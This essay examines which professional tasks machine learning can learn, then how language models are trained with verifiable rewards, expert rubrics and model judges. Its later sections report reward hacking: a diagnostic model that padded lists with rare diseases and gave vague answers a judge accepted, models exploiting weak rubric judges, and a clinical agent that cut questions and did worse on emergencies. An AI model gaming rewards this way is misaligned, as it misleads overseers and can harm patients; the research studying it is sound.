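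*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases from which someone learns with the cases in which that person later applies the lesson. It calls the environment kind if the two match, apart from random error. Its example is a personnel manager who selects applicants with a test and learns from experience how well the test works. The manager never sees how applicants with low scores would have done, because the company didn't hire them. If the people with high scores also get the best mentors, their good work may owe more to the mentoring than to their ability. And if the local university lowers its admission standards, next year's applicants will differ from the ones the manager knows. More experience like this might not help, because it would have the same gaps.

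Machine learning has the same difficulty with training data. A bank's records show who repaid a loan, but not whether the people it turned away would have. A hospital's records may show that patients with a dangerous condition did well, because doctors treated them more aggressively. Even Go isn't perfectly kind by this definition, since KataGo learned from self-play, which rarely produced the positions that the ring attack leads to.

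The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable signs and what happens next. The expert must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those relationships.

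Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. A trader's feeling about a share is different, because if public information could predict the share's future price, other traders would already have acted on it and the current price would reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore treat forecasts of individual shares as having close to zero validity, and medicine as having fairly high validity. A domain can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where skilled players lose many hands but make better bets on average.

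Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Researchers who found experts' decisions flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found experts impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the object of study stays the same. In his review, chess masters, accountants, test pilots and insurance analysts showed real expertise, but stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud, and a financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares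 are cheap.

### Lists for machines

Soon after AlphaGo's victory, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, argued in *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* (KDnuggets) that AI had made rapid progress only where people agree on what to maximise. He asked what number a doctor should maximise. A doctor has to weigh a longer life against the loss of a limb, and the right answer may differ from patient to patient.

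*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) proposed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The task should have well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of digital examples, and clear goals and feedback. The relationship between inputs and outputs should change slowly, and users should be able to tolerate some errors. The task should not require long chains of reasoning, a detailed explanation of the decision, or physical dexterity. Go requires long chains of reasoning, but the paper treated it as an exception because it can be simulated perfectly.

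The criterion about reasoning is now dated. Language models can work through long arguments, and Hassabis mentions in his conversation with Manyika that one of Google's models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models can also explain their answers, although the explanation may not describe how the network reached them. The other criteria depend less on the technology of 2017 and overlap with what Hassabis looks for in a project: a clear objective and either data or a simulator. He and Manyika discuss these in connection with science, where the objective might be to minimise the free energy of a physical system.

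In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei treats ease of checking as nearly the only property that matters. Some tasks, such as solving a Sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. According to his "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. He lists five conditions that make checking easy: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passing or failing. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them and improves on the best, has worked on one problem that meets all five: finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this type within a few years.

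His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all of these were easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because the record then contains too few hard-to-check tasks to show how AI would do on them. His claim is also limited to solvable tasks. Anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's share price by waiting a day, but there may be no reliable way to make one.

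### Seven features and their effect on learning

Merging these accounts gives seven features: a stated objective, a way to check results quickly and with few resources, low noise, a simulator or ample data, stable rules, visible information and tolerance of error. Physical dexterity also matters in surgery and on building sites, but Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attribute the difficulty of automating it more to the state of robotics than to machine learning.

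Before reinforcement learning can start, somebody has to express success as a number. If the number omits something, training won't teach the program to take it into account. A program that gets a point for every month its patients survive will choose a treatment that adds one month, even if the patients spend that month in severe pain. A graded objective also helps. Suppose a beginner program succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts and gets a reward only for success. It has a 99% chance of getting no reward in its first 100 attempts, which would leave it with nothing to learn from. A partial score would show which failures came closest. Self-play avoids the problem because both sides are equally strong, so each wins about half the games.

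The faster a program's results can be checked, the more it can practice. If each result had taken a week, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games would have taken about 94,000 years played one after another, or more than nine years with 10,000 running at once. Wei thinks this is why AI has progressed much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Noise increases the amount of practice a program needs. Suppose that each trial of a plan shows its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and that two plans differ in quality by *d*. After *n* trials of each plan, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To make *d* twice as large as this error, one needs

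n = 8σ²/d².

If the standard deviation of the results equals the difference between two plans' averages, eight trials of each plan are enough to tell which is better. If it is ten times the difference, each plan needs 800 trials, and if it is a hundred times, 80,000. The result of a Go game is exact, but it is a noisy measure of any single move, because the winner may have made several bad ones. AlphaGo Zero could play enough games for these errors to average out.

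A simulator shows a program what would have happened if it had acted differently, while records show only what people did and what followed. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell warn that a program trained on records learns correlations, which may not reflect causes. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards, but moving them to an ordinary ward wouldn't save them. Still, records can be enough for prediction, and in many fields accuracy keeps improving as the number of examples grows.

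A machine can still learn a task whose rules change, as long as new examples arrive faster than the rules change. Spam filters keep up with spammers because people receive so many new emails. Regular changes, such as the seasons, do little harm because a program can learn the pattern.

Missing information limits accuracy. Suppose a gene determines which of two drugs works for a patient, but medical records don't include that gene. Among patients whose records look alike, drug A works for 70% and drug B for 30%. The best a program can do is prescribe drug A to all of them, and it will be wrong 30% of the time even if it trains on another million records.

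Tolerance of error affects training as well as use, because a program that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. It also determines how much testing a finished system needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a failure, which may be possible in a simulator but not in a hospital.

### Go and nine professional tasks

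The ratings below are judgements, and many are debatable. They apply to the task as described, so the rating for writing a program that passes given tests assumes that someone else has already written the tests.

| Task | Stated objective | Fast, cheap check | Low noise | Simulator or ample data | Stable rules | Visible information | Tolerance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Good: win | Good: a program scores the board | Good: exact result | Good: perfect simulator | Good: rules never change | Good: both players see everything | Good: a lost game does no harm |
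| Engineering: shape a heat exchanger to a fixed specification | Good: weight, strength, cooling | Good: a computer calculates them | Good: small errors in the calculation | Good: well-tested physics | Good: physics doesn't change | Fair: real use may differ | Fair: prototypes reveal many faults |
| Engineering: write software that passes given tests | Good: pass the tests | Good: usually seconds | Fair: tests miss some faults | Good: the program can run its own code | Fair: other software changes | Good: code and error messages | Fair: harmless in testing, costly in use |
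| Engineering: decide what a new machine should do | Poor: users want different things | Poor: years until it is in use | Poor: sales have many causes | Poor: few similar projects | Fair: needs and prices shift | Poor: users leave much unsaid | Fair: easy to revise at first |
| Finance: predict which borrowers will default | Good: repaid or not | Fair: slow for new loans, instant for old ones | Poor: defaults are rare and often bad luck | Good: many past loans | Fair: recessions change the pattern | Fair: future job losses are unknown | Good: losses spread over many loans |
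| Finance: pick shares that beat the market | Good: return above the market's | Fair: instant on past prices, slow on future ones | Poor: luck outweighs skill | Fair: long records, but no simulator of other traders | Poor: traders copy what works | Poor: prices already reflect public facts | Fair: small positions limit losses |
| Finance: value a company for acquisition | Fair: the right price depends on the buyer | Poor: years | Poor: profits have many causes | Poor: few comparable deals | Poor: markets and rivals change | Poor: the seller knows more | Poor: one large purchase |
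| Medicine: recognise skin cancer in photographs | Good: cancer or not | Good: stored biopsy results | Fair: biopsies are sometimes wrong | Good: large image collections | Fair: cameras and patients vary | Fair: no touch, little history | Poor: a missed cancer can kill |
| Medicine: spot infection in a newborn | Good: infected or not | Fair: a laboratory test | Fair: early treatment blurs the result | Fair: few cases per hospital | Good: the same physiology | Fair: some signs go unrecorded | Poor: a missed infection can kill |
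| Medicine: choose treatment for a patient with several illnesses | Poor: length and quality of life conflict | Poor: months or years | Poor: health has many causes | Poor: few similar patients | Fair: new drugs appear | Poor: habits and illnesses stay hidden | Poor: harm may be permanent |

Designing a heat exchanger comes closest to Go. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report that design software produced one that met its requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design. But an engineer also has to decide what a new machine should do, and that task gets poor ratings in most columns. Finance and medicine are just as mixed. In medicine, recognising skin cancer is more like Go than like choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses.

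Adding up a domain's ratings doesn't show how learnable it is. Loan defaults are noisy, but a bank may have enough old loans for the noise to average out. Picking shares has a clear objective and can be checked quickly against past prices, but noise and competition from other traders may still prevent a program from learning anything useful.

Nye, Boyce and Sottilare, in *Defining the Ill-Defined*, came to a similar view while studying computer tutors. They argue that a whole domain is too large to classify usefully, because every domain includes both well-defined and ill-defined tasks. In their account, experts may disagree because they value the same result differently, work from different mental models, or agree on a goal that nobody can measure. Sometimes experts only seem to disagree. One programmer prefers short code and another prefers detailed documentation, but both might choose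 the same program once someone states what it is for. Better specifications could therefore improve some of the poor ratings for objectives.

Economists have also moved from rating jobs to rating tasks. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* describes research that scored every task in O*NET, an American database of occupations, on 23 criteria and then combined the scores for each job. But work doesn't come divided into labelled tasks. A doctor has to notice when a case that looks routine isn't. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise, and a list of separate tasks can easily leave it out.

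### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table derived from earlier cases turns the facts into a prediction. To assess suicide risk, for example, a psychologist could rely on an impression of the client or use a formula that combines the client's data with how common suicide is (Aegisdottir, 2006). Kahneman and Klein recount that the formulas in Meehl's review were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information available to the clinicians.

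*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those made by formulas across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and clinicians did better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They had some of their largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and digestive disorders and in predicting suicide attempts and job turnover. The review covered only predictions about people, so it provides strong evidence about psychology and parts of medicine but almost none about engineering or markets.

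Most of these formulas were far simpler than a neural network. Kahneman and Klein explain their success mainly by consistency. A formula gives a weak clue the same weight every time, while a person may judge the same case differently on different days. They found no study in which clinicians had overlooked a highly reliable clue that the formula used. When such clues exist and feedback is quick, people usually find them. The formulas outperformed clinicians on tasks that were hard for everyone, and were still often wrong. For example, if clinicians are right in 60% of cases, a formula that is 10% more accurate is right in 66% and still wrong in about a third.

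A machine can therefore beat the experts at a task and still do it poorly. Go players get clear feedback after every game, and the best had become so good that a program had to be extremely strong to beat them. In a field where experts get poor feedback, a program may only have to be consistent. Such a program can still be worthwhile, as in lending, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers. According to Kahneman and Klein, lending decisions are now faster, cheaper and fairer, although it remains hard to predict which borrowers will default.

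Kahneman and Klein also think that algorithms do much better than people at the other extreme, in very predictable settings such as automatic trains at airports, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. Between the extremes, a skilled person with good feedback is harder to beat. They say an algorithm needs a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable result, many similar cases, conditions that are unlikely to change, and enough benefit to justify its cost. Apart from the cost, these requirements closely resemble the features that help a neural network learn.

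### Is checking easier than producing?

Wei concedes that checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it makes people healthier would take years.

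Computer scientists study a formal version of this question, which is whether all problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (NP) can also be solved in polynomial time (P). Hassabis, like most computer scientists, suspects that they can't, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes differ, some problems are harder to solve than to check. That doesn't help with problems that have no quick check, and nobody knows a quick way to verify that a move wins in generalised Go. AlphaGo Zero learned without verifying individual moves, by playing millions of games to the end and using the results. A task can therefore be learnable even when nobody can check the individual decisions, as long as their results are easy to observe.

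Producing something can also be easier than checking it in simple arithmetic. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers instantly, but given only the product, an ordinary computer has no known way to confirm in a reasonable time that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the two primes. Similarly, engineers often submit stress calculations with a design, and bankers often list the source of each figure in a valuation. A client can insist on work that is easy to check.

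This is a good answer when the evidence for a claim fits in the submission, but it is less convincing when the claim is that something has no serious faults. If a reviewer points to an error in a program, others can usually confirm it quickly, but confirming a hundred errors doesn't prove there are no more. Bridges, valuations and treatment plans have the same problem, since one serious fault can outweigh everything that is right with them.

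Training makes this worse, much as more search does when a simulator is inaccurate, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. If one wrong answer in a thousand passes, training will make the program produce more answers of that kind. Wei requires the result of a check to track quality closely, but it must do so for the unusual answers that training produces as well as for the answers people normally give. Checking an answer is easier than producing one in many well-defined tasks, but for professional work this has to be established case by case.

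### Learning by imitation

Wei's rule is mainly about reinforcement learning, but programs can also learn by imitating people. In 2016, Lipton grouped conversation with medical decisions as problems with no clear objective, and wrote that chatbots couldn't match an average ten-year-old. Nobody has since written down the objective of a good conversation, yet language models converse fluently. They learned much of this by predicting existing text. A computer can check each prediction against what the writer wrote without judging whether the text is good.

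Brynjolfsson and Mitchell warn that a program trained to copy human decisions may be no better than the people it copies. AlphaGo Zero's victory over a similar network trained on human games is an example of this limit, but a program can sometimes outperform the people it copies. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's answers from the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used roughly the same approach as its clinician but applied it consistently.

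A program can also learn from several experts at once and may become better than any of them. But if it learns only from their decisions, it can't learn to use a clue that they all ignore. It needs results that don't depend on the experts' opinions. Biopsies supply such results for skin cancer, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report that programs trained on them have diagnosed it more accurately than doctors. Imitation should therefore bring AI close to the level of good professionals even in tasks where results can't be checked easily, but AI should far exceed that level mainly in tasks where they can.

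### Building a check

People can also create a check for a task that had none. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of tests for a program. Both take effort to prepare, but they make every later attempt easy to check. Hogarth and colleagues describe an equivalent for human learners. Participants who could watch simulated outcomes of a random process, one after another, gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

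Whether a check is worth the effort depends partly on how often it can be reused. Thousands of programs can train on the same mathematics problem, but a treatment plan for a patient with several illnesses may need new criteria for each patient. Experts can write such criteria as a rubric, a list of weighted points for scoring an answer, but the score is only as good as their judgement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in identifying experts by how they reason, and include superior, reproducible performance in their definition. A program trained to satisfy experienced professionals could learn their mistakes in the fields where Shanteau found that they did poorly.

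Hospitals can record more about their patients and engineers can write more tests, but some checks will remain slow or noisy however much effort people put into them. It takes ten years to learn whether a treatment improves ten-year survival. If a trader finds a reliable way to predict a share's price, trading on it will tend to move the price until the prediction is no longer profitable.

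## How are AI systems trained where answers cannot be checked automatically?

AlphaGo Zero could start without human examples because it played against itself and a program scored every game. No program can score a treatment plan or a company valuation this way. Developers of language models therefore first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it once it has already learned a lot.

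### Imitation first

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product

p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(s_k | s₁, …, s_{k−1}),

and training changes the weights so that texts people really wrote become more probable. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on questions paired with good answers.

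A model can learn a great deal about steel, tax law and anatomy in this way without a simulator of any of them, but it depends on what people have recorded. Engineering drawings show the design a team chose but seldom the ones it rejected, and banks have little reason to publish valuations that turned out badly. Some knowledge is never written down, as Buhmann found when he asked doctors to explain their judgements. Liu and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and that questions of tone or safety rarely have a single correct answer for a model to copy.

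### Rewards for answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can go beyond imitation with verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt *i* earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

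Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the eight attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training would have reinforced it more strongly.

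If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of such a wasted group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *G* is the size of the group. For groups of eight, 43% are wasted when the chance of success is 10%, and 92% when it is 1%. The method works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason to begin with imitation.

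FrontierMath, a collection of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how fast models have improved where answers are exact. On Tier 4, its hardest part, the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Between those scores, in June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which has 43 problems instead of the original 50. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can't account for much of the rise, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original Tier 4 even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to answer correctly. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from verifiable rewards, because developers changed many other things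 about their models in those fourteen months.

Exact checks also usually cover only the final answer, so a model can earn full reward for a lucky guess. And many questions have no answer that a simple rule can recognise. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites an analysis in which rules could verify the answers to about 60% of mathematical problems, but only 45% of complex questions from many fields.

### Reference answers and reward hacking

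When the correct answer is known but people can word it in many ways, developers can ask a second language model whether an answer matches it. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a model on 959 pathology cases with confirmed diagnoses. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diseases in order of likelihood, and requests further tests. A larger model looks for the confirmed diagnosis in the list. If it is in place *i* of a list of *n*, the reward is

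e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ)),

where τ is a constant. With τ at 1.5, the value used once test results are in, a single correct diagnosis earns 1. The correct diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns 0.56, and at the bottom 0.15. The formula therefore favours short lists with the right disease near the top.

The model still found ways to earn reward without diagnosing better. A few training cases involved rare diseases, so it began adding rare diseases to every list. Some of its diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. It also learned to give descriptions so vague that they fitted many diseases, and the judging model accepted these as matches. This is called reward hacking, where training raises the reward but the work it is supposed to measure does not improve or gets worse.

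Hua and colleagues responded by penalising contradictions and vague answers. To help the judging model recognise vagueness, they gave it the diseases that the original case reports had considered and ruled out. A diagnosis that also matched most of those diseases was too broad to be useful. The trained model was small, with about 7 billion weights, but its diagnostic accuracy was comparable to that of larger models. The method depends on case reports that record the rejected diseases, and only 384 of the 959 did.

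### Rubrics written by experts

A valuation or a piece of tax advice may have many acceptable forms, leaving no single reference answer to compare it with. Experts can write a rubric instead. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion must cover a single point that a reader can mark as true or false. Weights range from +10 for an essential point to −10 for a harmful or fundamental error. A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

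PRBench is a test, but rubrics like its own can also supply a training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which adds the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets to the weights of the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the total of all weights, with minus signs ignored throughout. For example, a rubric for a valuation might give 8 points for justifying the growth rate, 5 for a comparison with similar companies, 3 for showing how the result changes with the assumptions, and −4 for citing an irrelevant tax rule. An answer whose only fault is omitting the comparison earns (8 + 3 + 4) / 20, or 0.75. Such partial credit can give GRPO a signal even when no attempt in the group fully succeeds.

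Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert time. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, has only 80 tasks. According to the paper, such collections are small because each task is slow to prepare and suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tried to train a model using only a small amount of expert time. The model rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds more useful documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed these explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the meaning of the question (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A language model scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on every criterion, and the researchers combined these scores with a graded measure of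 how well the search had worked. They then trained the same 1.7-billion-weight model with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Groups with a learning signal | Searches with the answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No training, question left unchanged | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search measure | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search measure and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

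The graded search measure gave the model a signal in six times as many groups as the pass-or-fail reward, but the searches were no better than those using the original question. Adding the rubric hardly changed the number of groups with a signal, yet it improved the results, so the experts' criteria seem to have guided the training better. Two judging models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher, at 0.755 on average instead of 0.743.

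The method improved search results by about two percentage points over using the unchanged question. The headline figure of 6% is larger because it compares the method with the pass-or-fail reward, which had made searches worse than using the unchanged question. The experiment also provides little evidence about finance, because its questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge collection, and its search measure relied on known answers. It is still unclear whether 100 expert judgements would be enough for documents about pensions or fund rules, with no answer key.

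### Learned judges

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one or list its qualities. Developers can collect many such comparisons and train a network, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the standard method the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model differs greatly from the one that imitation produced, because without it the model may learn to give answers that score highly only because of mistakes in the reward model.

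A reward model can score any answer, including a condolence letter or an investment memo. But it has only learned which answers people like, and people may like an answer because it is long or confident. Ball also describes a pattern from earlier research in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while people's ratings of the answers fall.

Many developers skip the reward model and ask an existing language model to judge answers. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post, objects that this is circular when checking is almost as hard as solving. Verifying a translation, for example, more or less requires translating the passage again, and it is unclear why the second model should be more trustworthy than the first. A rubric partly answers this objection, because an expert has already worked out what the judge should look for. It is much easier to see whether an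 answer mentions a particular drug interaction than to think of the interaction. But the judge may still misread the text, and it can't penalise a mistake the expert didn't foresee.

### Does human disagreement set a ceiling?

Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the public results page for PRBench, reports that the judging model agreed with human experts on 80.2% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 79.6%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the amount by which agreement exceeds chance by the most it could exceed chance. If two experts would agree half the time by chance, their kappa is (0.796 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.59. That matches the 0.589 that Akyürek and colleagues found over 101 tasks, compared with 0.603 between the judge and the experts. On another measure, macro F1, the experts were slightly ahead,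 at 0.813 to 0.801. The model can therefore stand in for an expert about as well as another expert can, at least when judging whether answers meet criteria that somebody else has written.

Ball thinks disagreement among people limits what training on their preferences can achieve. He cites research in which annotators disagreed on 30–50% of subtle comparisons and argues that more computing power only amplifies this noise.

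But a model can be more consistent than the judges it learns from. If 70 out of 100 experts prefer treatment A to treatment B, a reward model learns to score A higher, and the model trained with it can then recommend A every time. The other 30 opinions narrow the gap between the scores but don't reverse it. Goldberg's formulas, which were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, benefited from the same effect.

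Combining the verdicts of several judges can also make the reward more accurate than any one judge. Suppose that every verdict has a right answer and that experts make mistakes independently and equally often. Two experts who are each right 88% of the time will then agree in about 79% of cases, close to the PRBench figure. A majority of three such experts will be right about 96% of the time, so a model trained on majority verdicts could become better than a single expert.

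The calculation holds only if the experts make mistakes independently. If all three learned the same outdated dose at medical school, they will all vote for it. Some disagreements reflect different values, such as different views on how much risk a client should take, and an average of those answers may suit nobody.

Marking by experts also limits how high a system can score on a test. Under the same assumptions, a system that was always right would agree with an expert only 88% of the time, and the other 12% of its answers would be marked wrong.

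Ball's preferred solution is to replace general questions with explicit requirements. He asked five annotators to assess 500 answers. When they judged whether an answer was good medical advice, their agreement (kappa) was 0.42. It rose to 0.73 when they judged whether the answer recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons not to use them, and to 0.98 with a written policy that a program could execute. The last result isn't surprising, because the annotators only had to run the program and report its result. They were also no longer judging whether the advice was good, since an answer can recommend only approved drugs and still recommend the wrong one.

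### What training does to a good judge

Agreement figures describe how a judge performs on ordinary answers, but training also rewards the model whenever the judge gives credit by mistake. To measure this effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give the model credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

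With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, more often than PRBench's experts agreed with each other. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that agreement of around 80% offers little protection once a model trains against the judge.

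A separate medical test, HealthBench, supports the panel's verdict, although the panel also consists of models and may be wrong. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, even though its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

In 36% of the cases where the weaker judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required several things and the answer included only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

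A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. The strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's when they rated overall quality without one. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so training had made the answers more complete, but it had also made them less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

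Researchers are studying how to keep models from exploiting flaws in the rubrics and judges that score them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to study when a model discovers each one, because several weaknesses of a judge act at once in ordinary training (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

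Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured the probability that the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

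### Rewarding steps in a simulated workplace

Much professional work consists of finding things out before deciding. Developers can train an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps, by building a simulated workplace that responds to its requests and scores the outcome. They can also reward useful intermediate steps.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, compared rewards for outcomes with rewards for steps. They built simulators for three tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the dose of a blood thinner. Each simulated patient has a hidden condition. The agent asks about one finding at a time, the simulator answers yes or no, and the agent eventually chooses an action. Its reward is

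R = U − 0.03 × (number of questions),

where U is a score for taking that action with that hidden condition. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Because the simulators are simple, Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible strategy, which in the pain task asks 3.9 questions on average.

They then trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion weights, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts. One version received only the reward above. Another also received credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about the hidden condition, in proportion to the fall in entropy (−Σ p ln p). If an answer changes the odds between two conditions from 50–50 to 90–10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. At the setting used for the pain task, this earns a credit of 0.07, more than twice the penalty for asking the question. For a third version, they trained asking and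 deciding separately. All three versions took the final test without the extra credit.

| Training in the pain task | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome and credit for useful questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
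| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Training on outcomes alone raised the agent's average score, partly by making it ask fewer questions, but it did worse on emergencies. The best strategy under the same reward formula asks more than twice as many questions as this agent did, so the formula itself didn't favor asking so few. Emergencies were rare, and asking less was an easy way to score slightly higher on all the other cases. Giving the agent credit for useful questions raised the average further, although it still asked far fewer than the best strategy does.

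The evidence on emergencies is limited. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the result for the 35 moderate-risk cases is more reliable. The results for the first two trained versions are averages over three training runs, while the result for the last comes from a single run. However, the same thing happened in the prescription task after the model had learned to ask carefully by imitating good examples. Outcome training cut its average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and raised its average score from 0.32 to 0.43, but its score on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.20 to 0.03.

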